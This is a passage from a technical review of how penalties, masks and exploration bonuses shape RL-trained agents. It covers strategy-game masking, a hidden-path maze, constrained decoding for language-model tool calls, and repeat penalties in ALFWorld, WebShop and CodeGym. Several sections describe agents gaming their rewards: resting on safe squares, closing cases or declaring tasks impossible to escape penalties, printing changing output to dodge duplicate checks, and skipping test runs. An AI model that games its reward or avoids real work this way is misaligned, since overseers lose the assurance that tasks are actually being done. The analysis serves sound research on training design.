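| 4×4 | 30.25 | 40.00 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 40.00 | 33.53 |
| 10×10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 40.00 | 25.93 |
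| 16×16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40.00 | 17.32 |
| 24×24 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 40.00 | 17.37 |

The effect of the penalty is clearest on the smallest map, because agents can learn the task there without a mask. A penalty of 0.01 raised the return from 30.25 to 40 and cut the time needed to reach 40 from 36% of training to 14%. With only four seeds, though, a single failed run could account for the difference in returns, since three runs at 40 and one at 0 would average 30.

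A penalty of 1 made the agent overly cautious. By the end of training it no longer selected any invalid units, but it also harvested nothing. It had received its first positive reward after 0.53% of training, or about 2,650 steps, at about the same point as the other agents on that map. The break-even rule explains why it still ended up harvesting nothing. A random choice of square is wrong seven times in eight, so 200 random orders lose about 175 in penalties, far more than the 40 that a good harvest earns. With a penalty of 0.01, the same orders lose only 1.75.

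On the three larger maps, no agent without a mask earned more than 1 per game. The agents with no penalty failed too, so the penalty cannot be the main cause. They failed because there were so many invalid orders. With the mask, which removed most of those orders, agents earned 40 on every map.

The penalty did change how the agents failed. On the 10×10 map, the unpenalised agent selected an invalid unit in about 193 of its 200 orders. With any penalty, that number fell to zero. The penalised agents had learned to select only valid units, as the mask would have ensured, but they still hardly harvested. One likely reason is that they were also penalised for other kinds of invalid orders, such as harvesting in the wrong direction, which masked agents could try without penalty. Doing nothing is a valid order and carries no penalty. The paper does not report which valid orders the penalised agents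 gave, and it does not test an agent with both a mask and a penalty, which would show whether this explanation is right.

A smaller penalty did not help on these maps. The PPO program that Huang and Ontañón used divides advantages by their standard deviation, much as GRPO does. In a batch with no harvests, a penalty of 0.01 can therefore cause updates about as large as a penalty of 0.1 would.

The time to the first reward varied less consistently with the penalty. On the 10×10 map it was 3.41% of training with no penalty, 1.57% with a penalty of 0.01 and 3.43% with a penalty of 1. (The paper's text gives 3.43% for the penalty of 0.01, but its table lists it under the penalty of 1.) On the 16×16 map, all four settings took between 0.40% and 0.44%. Masked agents needed at most 0.08% on any map, or about 400 steps. The penalties did not consistently delay the first harvest, so they did their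 harm later, when agents failed to repeat it.

### Taking the mask away

When the mask was removed, the masked agents' returns fell from 40 to between 17 and 34, and on the largest map they selected an invalid unit in about 151 of 200 orders. As the four-action example shows, a masked action has a gradient of zero, so training never teaches the network to avoid it. Even without the mask, these agents did much better on the larger maps than any penalised agent. On the smallest map, the agent trained with a penalty of 0.01 did better, with a return of 40 against 33.5.

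The loss from removing a mask can be much larger. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Their best-performing type of network earned 45.6 with its mask and −0.9 without it. When they also trained the network to predict which actions were valid, it earned 43.2 using those predictions as the mask. But an agent trained without a mask earned 43.9, so with only 43 actions an agent can eventually learn the rules by trial and error.

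Zabounidis and colleagues also explain why learning without a mask is slow. Climbing down a staircase is invalid almost everywhere, so training makes it less likely in those states. Because all states share the same network parameters, the action also becomes less likely at staircases the agent has yet to reach. Its probability there fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. This happened without a specific penalty, because invalid actions led to less reward than valid ones. In their proof, the action becomes less likely faster when its advantage is more negative, so a penalty should make the problem worse. Similarly, if most of the complaints agent's early refund requests are refused, training may make refunds less likely even when the delivery date is already on file.

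A designer can also keep the mask while teaching the network the rules. Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, add the total probability of all invalid actions to the training loss. This makes invalid actions less likely without the agent having to try them, and it leaves the reward unchanged. They chose not to test a reward penalty, partly because they expected it to shift learning from scheduling to the rules.

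### Constrained output for language models

Language-model agents differ from these game agents in two ways. They have usually seen many tool calls in earlier training, so their chance of writing a valid one is far higher than 0.0034. The failures on the larger maps are therefore weak evidence about language models, but the result for a penalty of 1 is relevant wherever mistakes are still common. Language-model agents also write their actions as text, and nobody can list every possible database query in advance.

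Constrained output works without the missing list by masking individual tokens that would break a grammar, a set of rules for well-formed calls. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains a model by reinforcement learning with such a mask and treats the constrained model as the policy, as Huang and Ontañón do with their network and its mask.

A token mask filters one token at a time without accounting for how likely each token is to lead to a valid call, which can distort the choice between valid calls. Suppose a model starts a call with token A 90% of the time but completes only 1% of those calls validly. It starts with token B the other 10% of the time and always completes those calls validly. Without the mask, 92% of the model's valid calls start with B. The mask permits both tokens because both can lead to a valid call. The constrained model therefore still starts with A 90% of the time, and then has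 to finish a call that it would almost never have written without the mask.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that a constraint never makes the right answer less likely, provided that the constraint permits this answer and that the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. If the unconstrained model gives the right answer with probability $P$, the constrained model gives it with probability $P/Z$. Here $Z$ is the product, over the answer's tokens, of the share of probability that the mask leaves in place, so it is at most 1. The example above is consistent with this proof, since the call starting with B stays at 10% while the other valid call rises from 0.9% to 90%.

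A constraint must permit the right answer, and this condition often fails when the right answer is to call no tool. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave three small Qwen3 models a choice of ten tool names or "None". Restricting the output to these eleven options made the models choose the right tool more often in both English and Korean. But they correctly declined less often in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points. "None" was always available, but the models could no longer explain themselves first or decline in other words. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) found the same trade-off. A constraint raised one model's tool-choice accuracy from 49.5% to 78.1% on one benchmark but cut a smaller model's reliability score from 83.6% to 60.9% on another.

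A badly specified mask can also stop an agent from using tools. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, investigated a deployed agent that had stopped calling tools once its developers required answers in a fixed JSON format. The software had turned the format into a token mask that blocked the tokens that open a tool call. The agent looked overly cautious although nobody had penalised it. Reinforcement learning cannot correct such an error while the mask is in place, because an action with zero probability never appears in a rollout. The solution was to let the model call its tools first and apply the format only to the final answer.

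Designers can still mask whole groups of tools when they know which ones a situation allows. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes how the commercial agent Manus does this. Its browser tools share one name prefix and its command-line tools share another, so the software can restrict the agent to one group by fixing the first few tokens of the tool name.

Where the environment can list every valid action, changing the list can also widen exploration. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to play chess with the permitted moves written in the prompt. A move outside the list incurred a fixed penalty and ended the attempt. If a group of attempts missed the best move, the trainer removed the moves already tried from the list and sampled again. The models solved more chess puzzles than models trained with ordinary GRPO, and a 3-billion-parameter model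 overtook a 7-billion-parameter one trained without the shrinking list. The penalty alone would not have forced the models to try new moves, since they could have avoided it by repeating one legal move.

Where neither a grammar nor a fixed list can prevent refusals, the agent has to learn which actions are valid by trying them. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) study this case in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*. They object to penalties here because a penalty mixes information about validity with information about reward. Rewards can vary by chance, so an agent needs many samples to estimate them, but in their setting an action that is invalid in a given state is always invalid there, so one attempt is enough. Their algorithm records every refusal and never repeats an action that it could have identified as invalid. If $d$ numerical features determine which actions are valid, it makes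 at most $d$ mistakes. The guarantee assumes that each attempt reveals an exact validity score, which real tools rarely provide. For language-model agents, Ji similarly recommends leaving failed actions in the history because the model is then less likely to repeat them.

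## A cost on wrong steps in a hidden-path maze

On the larger maps of the strategy game, agents failed with or without a penalty, so those runs cannot show how much harm the penalty did. In August 2026, Malegaonkar and colleagues published a cleaner comparison. Their agents sometimes solved a maze when mistakes carried no penalty, but none solved it once each mistake carried a small one.

### The maze and the penalty

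The maze, called Mystery Path, is a grid of 7 by 7 squares. An invisible path leads from a starting square on one edge to a goal on the opposite edge. The agent sees its own position and the goal. If it steps off the path, it goes back to the start, but the path stays the same, so the agent can find its way by trial and error if it remembers which steps failed. Each episode has a new path and lasts at most 128 steps.

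Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues (2023) designed the maze in *Memory Gym* to test memory and did not penalize mistakes. The *Memory Gym* documentation on PyPI lists a default reward of zero for falling off the path.

Malegaonkar and colleagues used PPO to train six types of neural network on the maze. Five of them carry a summary of the past from one step to the next, and the sixth has no memory. Of the five, GRU and LSTM are long-established designs, while RetNet, GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2 are newer. They trained each type for 20 million steps in ten runs with different random seeds. The success rate is the share of test attempts that reached the goal, averaged over the last fifth of the tests.

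The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal. In the penalised version, it also loses 1/128 each time it falls by stepping off the path, so an agent that fell on every step would lose at most 1 in total. Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that this penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because falls are avoidable. An agent that follows the path directly to the goal earns 1 in both versions.

This is strictly true only for an agent that knows the path or guesses it correctly. The path is new each time, so a real agent has to fall sometimes, and the best penalised agents in the study still fell about seven times per attempt. But seven falls reduce the reward by only 0.05, so an agent that can search well still gets far more reward by searching than by staying put.

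### The collapse

Without the penalty, the five networks with memory reached the goal in 14% to 20% of attempts, and the network without memory in 6%. With the penalty, none of the six reached it.

The agents had stopped looking for the path. Over the last 80% of training, the median number of falls per attempt was zero, and attempts ran for the full 128 steps. Policy entropy stayed high, so the agents were still choosing almost at random, but only among moves that kept them on safe squares.

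An agent can combine high entropy with no falls only if it has several safe moves to choose from, and published descriptions of the maze differ on which moves exist. Malegaonkar and colleagues list up, down, left and right, as does *AGaLiTe* (2023), which used the maze to test another network design. With those moves, an agent that has just started can be sure of very few safe choices, such as pushing against the edge of the grid. *Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations* (2024) lists moving forward, turning left, turning right and doing nothing. Three of those four actions are always safe, and an agent that chose evenly among them would have 79% of the maximum entropy. The agents' behaviour fits this list better. Whichever list is correct, the agents had found a free resting state, a situation in which an agent can stay indefinitely without penalty.

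### Why resting wins early in training

In this maze, the break-even rule requires the chance of success to exceed the expected number of falls divided by 128. Suppose an untrained agent happens to reach the goal in 5% of attempts. It then breaks even at 6.4 falls per attempt. A trained GatedDeltaNet agent falls about that often, and an untrained one surely falls more. If the untrained agent falls once every four steps, it loses 0.25 per attempt in penalties and gains 0.05 from its successes, for an average of −0.20, while an agent that rests gets 0.

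The comparison reverses for a skilled agent. One group of penalised GatedDeltaNet agents, which trained with an exploration bonus, ended with 6.7 falls per attempt and a 66% success rate. That works out to a reward of about 0.61 per attempt, excluding the bonus (these sums also ignore the study's mild discounting of later rewards). The penalised agents without a bonus never reached that level of skill, because each update moved them towards resting while they were still bad at searching.

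Once an agent rests all the time, it has almost nothing to learn from. Every attempt earns zero, and PPO's second network, which predicts future reward, correctly predicts zero, so the advantages are also zero. A stray step off the path brings a penalty and pushes the agent back to its safe squares. The goal is at least six correct moves away, so an occasional stray step almost never leads there.

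Malegaonkar and colleagues describe the collapse as a failure of sampling. They report that penalised agents without a bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps, so these agents had no success to learn from. In the twelve runs for which the paper gives the figure, agents with a bonus first reached the goal after 337 to 9,376 steps.

The trainer collected 512 steps from each of 16 parallel copies of the maze before each update, or 8,192 steps in total. Going by these step counts, eleven of the twelve runs reached the goal before the first update, so the bonus could not yet have changed the agent's behaviour. Untrained agents without a bonus should have been about as likely to reach it. They may well have done so a few times early on and given up anyway, as the break-even calculation predicts if successes are rare and falls are frequent.

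### Rescue by an exploration bonus

Malegaonkar and colleagues then repeated the training with two kinds of exploration bonus. E3B, from *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022), gives the agent a bonus at every step, and a larger one if the current observation differs from earlier ones in the same attempt. In a small grid, this works much like counting visits to each square. NovelD, described in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022), rewards the agent for moving from a familiar state to a less familiar one, but only the first time it reaches that state in each attempt.

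The table gives success rates with and without the penalty.

| Network | No penalty | No penalty, E3B | No penalty, NovelD | Penalty | Penalty, E3B | Penalty, NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
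| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Both bonuses ended the collapse in every network with memory. GatedDeltaNet's success rate reached 0.58 with E3B and 0.59 with NovelD, more than three times its rate with neither penalty nor bonus. The network without memory hardly benefited, since it couldn't remember where it had fallen and so couldn't use what it discovered.

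Averaged over all steps, E3B's bonus was 2.6 times the penalty for one fall, while NovelD's was only 0.3 times. Malegaonkar and colleagues infer that a bonus can work without exceeding the penalty. In their words, recovery involves "breaking stagnation rather than outbidding the penalty".

That inference is weaker than it looks, because the ratio compares a bonus averaged over all steps with a penalty that applies only to falls. NovelD's bonus averaged about 0.0023 per step. Over an attempt of 64 steps, that adds up to 0.15, nearly three times the 0.05 penalty for seven falls. The penalties would exceed the bonus only if the agent fell on more than 29% of its steps. NovelD also concentrates its bonus on first visits, so a step onto a new square can add more reward than a fall takes away. A resting agent makes no first visits, so it gets no bonus after the start. NovelD could therefore have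 rescued the agent simply because the bonus outweighed the penalties. Ruling this out would require an experiment in which the total bonus stays below the total penalties the agent receives.

With NovelD, the weaker bonus, the penalty still lowered the success of GRU, LSTM and Mamba-2 by five or six percentage points, compared with three points or fewer with E3B. The penalty did not lower the success of RetNet or GatedDeltaNet with NovelD.

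A bonus can also be too strong. In the version without a penalty, Malegaonkar and colleagues tried the E3B bonus at about three times its usual weight on two of the networks. Success after five million steps fell from about 22% to zero, although they ran this test only once per network. The result fits Dupty and colleagues' concern about strong rewards for novelty.

Another version of the maze had no penalty and rewarded the agent with 0.1 for each step forward along the path. Without any bonus, RetNet reached the goal in 75% of attempts and GatedDeltaNet in 67%. Adding E3B lowered the average for the five networks with memory from 49% to 39%, probably because it interfered with a reward that already guided them along the path. But the progress reward requires the designer to know the path, and the study did not combine it with the penalty.

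### A second maze without a collapse

A penalty of similar relative size did no such damage in a second maze. Farama's *Memory*, the maze's documentation, describes a small room containing an object and a hallway that ends in a split, with an object on each side. The agent must reach the object that matches the one in the room. An attempt ends when the agent reaches either object or runs out of time. Malegaonkar and colleagues allowed 845 steps and penalized each move by 1/845.

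In the version where the agent sees only a 3-by-3 area, GRU, LSTM and RetNet succeeded about half the time, the same as guessing, with or without the penalty. With the penalty, GatedDeltaNet's success rate fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and Mamba-2's from 0.86 to 0.79, but results varied so much between runs that these drops may be due to chance. The success rate of the network without memory rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Some of its runs without the penalty never succeeded, and a penalty on every move may have discouraged wandering.

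Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the second maze having no state where an agent can rest without penalty. However, their appendix describes a penalty-free action called "done", which Farama lists as unused. An agent could choose it 845 times and end with zero, just as agents in the hidden-path maze did by staying on safe squares.

The break-even rule offers a better explanation. An agent that walks to one of the two objects at random wins half the time, so it can make up to 422 moves before resting becomes the better choice. If it takes 20 moves, it loses 0.02 in penalties and nets 0.48 on average. Untrained agents in the hidden-path maze had no such easy gain. A resting state without penalties therefore causes a collapse only if early attempts also lose more in penalties than they earn in rewards.

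Even without a penalty, a small reward for returning to familiar squares can hurt an agent's performance. In another version of the hidden-path maze, falls carried no penalty, but the agent earned about 0.0008 each time it returned to a square it already knew. It could collect at most 0.1 this way in a whole attempt, compared with 1 for reaching the goal. The success rates of the networks with memory still fell to between 2% and 7%. Adding E3B brought RetNet back up to 55% and GatedDeltaNet to 62%, close to their results with E3B and no reward for returning.

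### Free resting states for agents that use tools

These results come from small worlds with only a handful of possible moves and a single learning algorithm. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested only one penalty size in the penalised maze, so the study cannot show how small a penalty would have been harmless. They also did not test transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Because of its earlier training, a language model may start above the break-even point on easy tasks, but on tasks it almost never solves, it is in much the same position as the untrained agents in the maze.

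Tool-using agents can stop making progress in many ways. An agent can repeat a search that always works, list the same folder again, call a "wait" command or keep reasoning without calling a tool. It can also end the attempt early by giving an unsupported answer or declaring the task impossible. None of these brings a penalty if the designer penalizes only errors and gives every unsuccessful attempt the same reward of zero.

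Suppose the complaints agent loses 0.01 for each refused refund and nothing for searching the policy documents. If its early attempts to arrange a refund lose more in penalties than they gain in reward, training favours repeating the search for "late delivery" until the 30-step limit. If the designer also penalises repeated searches, the agent can still avoid every penalty by closing the case immediately.

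Training records can reveal this kind of collapse. In the maze, falls dropped to zero, but attempts ran to the time limit and the agent stopped succeeding. For the complaints agent, the equivalent would be almost no refusals, but also fewer refund requests and no more completed refunds. The refusal count alone would look like progress. An agent that closes cases immediately would produce the same pattern, but with short attempts.

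## Repeated useless steps in household and shopping tasks

In the hidden-path maze, penalised agents avoided every penalty by staying on squares they already knew to be safe. Agents can't avoid a penalty on repetition this way, because an agent that stays put soon gets an observation it has already had. In October 2026, Dupty and colleagues trained a small language model with such a penalty, and their experiment is the clearest evidence so far that a small penalty can broaden exploration.

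### ALFWorld and WebShop

In ALFWorld, the agent reads a description of a room and receives a chore, such as cooling a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. It must first find the mug, and it can learn what a cupboard holds only by going there or opening it. Each prompt lists the actions the environment currently permits, but the model can still write something else. If an action's preconditions do not hold, the environment always responds "Nothing happens." An attempt lasts at most 50 steps.

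WebShop simulates an online shop with more than 1.1 million products. The agent reads a description of the item a customer wants, searches for it, opens product pages and buys something, all within 15 steps. If it clicks on something that is not on the page, the shop ignores the click and returns the same page.

Dupty and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that five current large models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5, solved all 134 household test tasks in ALFWorld with only a prompt. The experiment by Dupty and colleagues is therefore mainly informative about agents that still fail often.

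### The rule and its two assumptions

The training program keeps a list of every distinct observation in the current attempt. After each action, it compares the new observation with the list, character by character. If $s_t$ is the list and $o_{t+1}$ the new observation, the extra reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\gamma & \text{if } o_{t+1} \in s_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$ is the size of the penalty (not a discount factor, as in earlier formulas). The program adds each new observation to the list but gives no reward for it. The list starts afresh with every attempt.

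Suppose the agent tries to cool a mug it is not holding. The reply "Nothing happens." is new, so the agent receives no penalty. If it then tries to heat the mug, it gets the same reply and a penalty of $\gamma$, even though it has never tried that action before.

This teaches the agent about preconditions if two assumptions hold. The first is that every failed action returns the same text. Only the first failure in an attempt then goes unpenalized, so the agent learns to avoid failed actions in general, not just to avoid repeating one. The second is that a failed action leaves the environment unchanged, so an agent that avoids such actions loses no information.

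Both assumptions fit ALFWorld better than they fit office software. The complaints agent's refund tool might give a different reason for each refusal, and the penalty would then not apply. That seems right, since the agent learns something from each new reason. The second assumption can fail when a call times out, since the call may already have taken effect.

The penalty also covers more of the attempt than the agent can probably see. Dupty and colleagues built on verl-agent, the training framework from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025). Feng and colleagues put only the two most recent observations and actions in each ALFWorld or WebShop prompt. Dupty and colleagues kept the framework's other settings, so their agent probably had the same short memory. If so, it could lose reward for returning to a cupboard whose contents were no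 longer in its prompt. Searching systematically would help it avoid this even without a longer memory.

### Coverage at a fixed episode length

If an attempt contains $L$ observations and $D$ of them are duplicates, the agent has had $L-D$ distinct observations, and its total penalty is

$$-\gamma D = -\gamma\,(L - |s_L|)$$

where $|s_L|$ is the length of the list at the end. For a fixed $L$, the agent with the smallest penalty is therefore the one with the most distinct observations. Dupty and colleagues also derive limits on state entropy $H$, here calculated from the share of steps that return each observation:

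$$\ln L - \frac{D+1}{L}\ln(D+1) \;\le\; H \;\le\; \ln(L-D)$$

A full ALFWorld attempt has 51 observations, including the initial one. State entropy is between 1.84 and 3.04 with 30 duplicate observations, and between 3.41 and 3.71 with 10. Reducing duplicates from 30 to 10 therefore always raises state entropy.

The result depends on attempts having a fixed length. An attempt that stops after one step has no duplicates and a penalty of zero, the same as an attempt with 50 new observations. If an agent can stop at any time, the penalty doesn't favor the longer attempt. In ALFWorld, failed attempts ran until the step limit, so length was fixed for the attempts where it mattered most.

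### The same agent with and without the penalty

In the controlled comparison, Dupty and colleagues trained two agents from the same model, with the same prompts, settings and random seed, on the same games in the same order. One agent had no repeat penalty, while the other lost 1/40 of the success reward for each duplicate. After 100 training steps, they tested both on 128 attempts in scenes from the training set and 128 in unseen scenes.

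| Measure | Seen, no penalty | Seen, penalty | Unseen, no penalty | Unseen, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate observations | 59.3% | 37.0% | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Distinct locations per attempt | 4.68 | 6.17 | 4.87 | 6.88 |
| Failed actions after the first, per attempt | 9.87 | 4.65 | 10.12 | 5.09 |
| Recovery (next action after a failed one is permitted) | 47.2% | 59.9% | 50.8% | 64.2% |
| Attempts in which the agent saw the target | 76.6% | 87.5% | 64.8% | 85.9% |
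| Tasks solved | 39.1% | 57.8% | 34.4% | 52.3% |

The penalty targets duplicates directly, so their fall is the least surprising result. The agent got no reward for visiting more locations or finding the target, so those gains are better evidence of broader exploration. The penalised agent also made them in fewer steps, averaging 31.0 in seen scenes compared with 37.9 for the other agent.

The order of events during training supports the same reading. Around step 50, both agents solved about 21% of their training tasks, but the penalised agent had 21.6 distinct observations per attempt and the other had 14.7. By step 100, the penalised agent solved 49.3% of its tasks and the other solved 41.9%. The broader search therefore came before most of the gain in success and was not just a by-product of it. Over all of training, the penalised agent reached about 116,000 distinct combinations of game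 and observation, compared with 85,000 for the other, so it was not repeating the same varied sequence of steps in every attempt.

In one task, two agents had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. Both picked up the mug in three steps. The penalised agent then went to the fridge and finished in eight steps. The other kept trying to go to the place where it already was, and 31 of its 50 steps returned "Nothing happens."

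The main weakness is that Dupty and colleagues trained each agent only once. The 19-point gap in seen scenes is about three times the random error expected from 128 test attempts, but that error doesn't include variation between training runs. Another run could have produced a larger or smaller gap.

### Final success rates and a second penalty

After 300 training steps, the penalised agent solved 94.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 78.3% of WebShop tasks. Dupty and colleagues compare these figures mainly with results they quote from other papers.

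| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4% | 51.5% | quoted |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | quoted |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% | quoted |
| ProxMO | 90.6% | 67.1% | quoted |
| PPO with the repeat penalty | 94.0% | 78.3% | own runs |

The 40-point gap with plain PPO combines the effects of the penalty and of longer training, because Feng and colleagues trained their agents for only 150 steps and Dupty and colleagues do not report a 300-step PPO agent without the penalty.

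They did retrain one competitor, Feng and colleagues' GiGPO. To evaluate single actions, GiGPO groups all the moments when attempts at the same task reached the same state, and compares the rewards that followed each action. A reward counts for 5% less for each step it is delayed. Suppose an agent on a results page opens the wrong product, goes back, opens the right one and buys it for a reward of 10. Opening the right product was one step from the reward and is worth 9.5, while opening the wrong one was three steps away and is worth 8.6. If another attempt clicked "next page" on the same results page and failed, that click is worth 0. GiGPO adds this comparison to the usual GRPO advantage for the whole attempt, so a detour counts against an agent without a separate penalty for repeats.

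The penalised agent solved 95.3% of tasks in seen scenes and 94.5% in unseen scenes, compared with 89.1% and 82.8% for the retrained GiGPO agent. The two agents used different training methods, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty either. GiGPO did better on some measures. In seen scenes, 98% of its actions had their preconditions met, compared with about 97% for the penalised agent. In unseen scenes, it recovered from failed actions in 78.1% of cases, compared with 64.6%. The agents differed more in how they failed. In unseen scenes, duplicates made up 67% of observations in GiGPO's failed attempts, but only 25% in the penalised agent's.

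The saving in steps is harder to judge because the paper gives two conflicting mean lengths for GiGPO's ALFWorld attempts, 32.3 and 14.7 steps. The corresponding means for the penalised agent are 22.0 and 12.5.

There is no comparison of WebShop results with and without the penalty. The share of repeated steps fell only slightly, from 43.3% with GiGPO to 40.8%, so fewer repeats can explain little of the gain in success.

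A penalty for invalid actions complicates all these comparisons. Feng and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for success and subtracted 0.1 for each invalid action, with every training method and in both environments, although their paper does not define which actions count as invalid. The quoted PPO, GRPO and GiGPO agents were therefore already trained with this penalty. Dupty and colleagues never mention it, but they otherwise kept the framework's settings, so it was probably active in their runs too, including the one labelled as having no penalty. If so, the controlled comparison measures the effect of adding a repeat penalty to an existing invalid-action penalty.

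The penalties for duplicates and invalid actions could also overlap. With a success reward of 10, each duplicate deducts 0.25. If refused actions count as invalid, the first failure in an attempt deducts 0.1 instead of nothing, and each later one deducts 0.35 because both penalties apply.

### Three penalty sizes

Dupty and colleagues tried three penalty sizes. The total penalties below are given as multiples of the success reward. The column for 30 duplicates represents a typical attempt early in training, when about 63% of the penalised agent's 47 steps returned something it had already seen.

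| Penalty per duplicate | 50 duplicates | 30 duplicates | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 5.0 | 3.0 | unstable |
| 1/40 | 1.25 | 0.75 | clear improvement |
| 1/100 | 0.5 | 0.3 | same as the baseline |

A 50-step attempt can have at most 50 duplicates. An agent whose every action fails gets 49, because its first "Nothing happens." is new. The paper gives no success rates for the two rejected penalty sizes and does not explain why the largest failed. One likely reason is that avoiding ten duplicates was worth as much as completing the chore, so differences in repetition outweighed the reward for success.

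As a safeguard, *My FAULT* caps the total penalty below the reward for success. The penalty that worked, 1/40 per duplicate, can exceed this cap, so a success with more than 40 duplicates scores below a failure with none. At 1/100 per duplicate, every success scores above every failure, but the penalty had no visible effect. The cap is therefore cautious and can rule out a useful penalty.

The penalised agent also kept going when, by the break-even rule, it should have given up. After 25 training steps, it solved 11% of its tasks and lost about 0.75 per attempt to penalties, for an average reward of roughly −0.64. A negative balance made agents give up in the maze, but in ALFWorld standing still incurs about 1.2 in penalties, because nearly every idle step returns a duplicate. An agent that can't yet solve the chore can therefore reduce its losses only by finding something new.

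This would change if the agent could declare a chore impossible and receive zero. At 30 duplicates per attempt, it would then need a success rate above 75% to make trying worthwhile. Dupty and colleagues did not test such an agent. WebShop comes closest, since the agent can end an attempt by buying any product. Their agent's attempts there were only slightly shorter than GiGPO's (5.18 steps against 5.53) and more successful, so there is no sign of hasty buying.

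An agent whose tools return free-form output can also avoid the penalty without reaching a different state. With a command line, it can print 1, then 2, then 3, and never see a duplicate observation. A search agent can reword a query to get the same documents in a different order. Dupty and colleagues argue that an agent can avoid the penalty only by reaching a different state, but their argument assumes that the agent does not control the text of its observations.

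### Repeats that are useful

Some repeated observations are informative. Suppose an agent checks ten times whether a long job has finished and gets the reply "running" each time. Nine of the replies are duplicates, so with a penalty of 1/40 per duplicate the agent loses 0.225, nearly a quarter of the reward for success. It might learn to wait longer between checks, which would be an improvement, or to carry on before the job is done.

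A coding agent faces a similar problem when it edits a program, reruns the tests and sees the same failure. The result is useful information because it shows that the edit did not work. But the rule penalises the test run rather than the edit, so the agent can avoid the penalty by no longer testing. Test reports often include the running time, which makes each report slightly different. An exact comparison would then miss the repeated failure, but it would also miss an agent that reruns the tests without changing anything.

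The rule also penalises necessary repetition in shopping tasks. An agent that opened the wrong product had to return to the results page to find the right one, which may be one reason why repetition in WebShop stayed above 40%.

A designer could exempt status checks, or clear the list after any action that changes the environment. Both options require the designer to know which actions qualify. The second could also let the agent avoid the penalty by making a trivial edit before each repeat.

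### Learning from loops in DeLoop

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition. A step is a loop only if the agent makes the same call with the same arguments and gets exactly the same result as before. This excludes two different failed actions that return the same error message, but a repeated status check that returns "running" still counts as a loop, as does a test run that fails in the same way after an edit.

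Their main environment is CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks for tool-using agents. In one task, an agent counts clusters of online servers on a grid. The agent searched three times for an unvisited server and got the same coordinates each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. It later marked the server, which allowed the search to move on.

DeLoop turns such episodes into training examples. The looping call becomes the rejected action, and the first later call that differs from it and is not itself a loop becomes the preferred action. Both are paired with the history just before the loop. The model then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

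$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the history, $y^+$ the preferred action, $y^-$ the rejected one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls as the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The method needs no task reward. About 83% of the 8,000 training pairs came from failed attempts.

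Chen and colleagues also used the same loop detector in GRPO, to subtract a penalty for each looping step. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, when the software summarised older parts of the history to save space.

| Training | Tasks with a loop | Steps per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 15.00 | 25.1% |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 4.67 | 25.9% |
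| GRPO, penalty per looping step | 15.0% | 6.39 | 24.7% |
| GRPO, one loop-based reward per attempt | 47.3% | 13.53 | 25.3% |

The penalty worked much better when it fell on the looping step than when a single reward covered the whole attempt. But neither the penalty nor preference training helped this model solve noticeably more tasks. Larger models did solve more tasks with DeLoop, rising from 45.1% to 52.3% with 14 billion parameters and from 37.7% to 44.8% with 32 billion. In ALFWorld, a variant trained on pairs from several environments halved the share of attempts with loops, from 55.2% to 27.6%, but success rose only from 37.3% to 38.1%. Reducing repeats therefore does not reliably bring the kind of gain that Dupty and colleagues found.

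Some loops come from missing information. When Chen and colleagues deleted the record of the latest call from an untrained agent's history, the agent repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was there. Penalizing the agent cannot restore the record, so the agent can only learn habits that work without it.

CodeGym also gives the agent an exit, a call named `Done` that submits an answer and ends the attempt. At 250 points where the untrained agent had looped, Chen and colleagues examined what each agent would do next:

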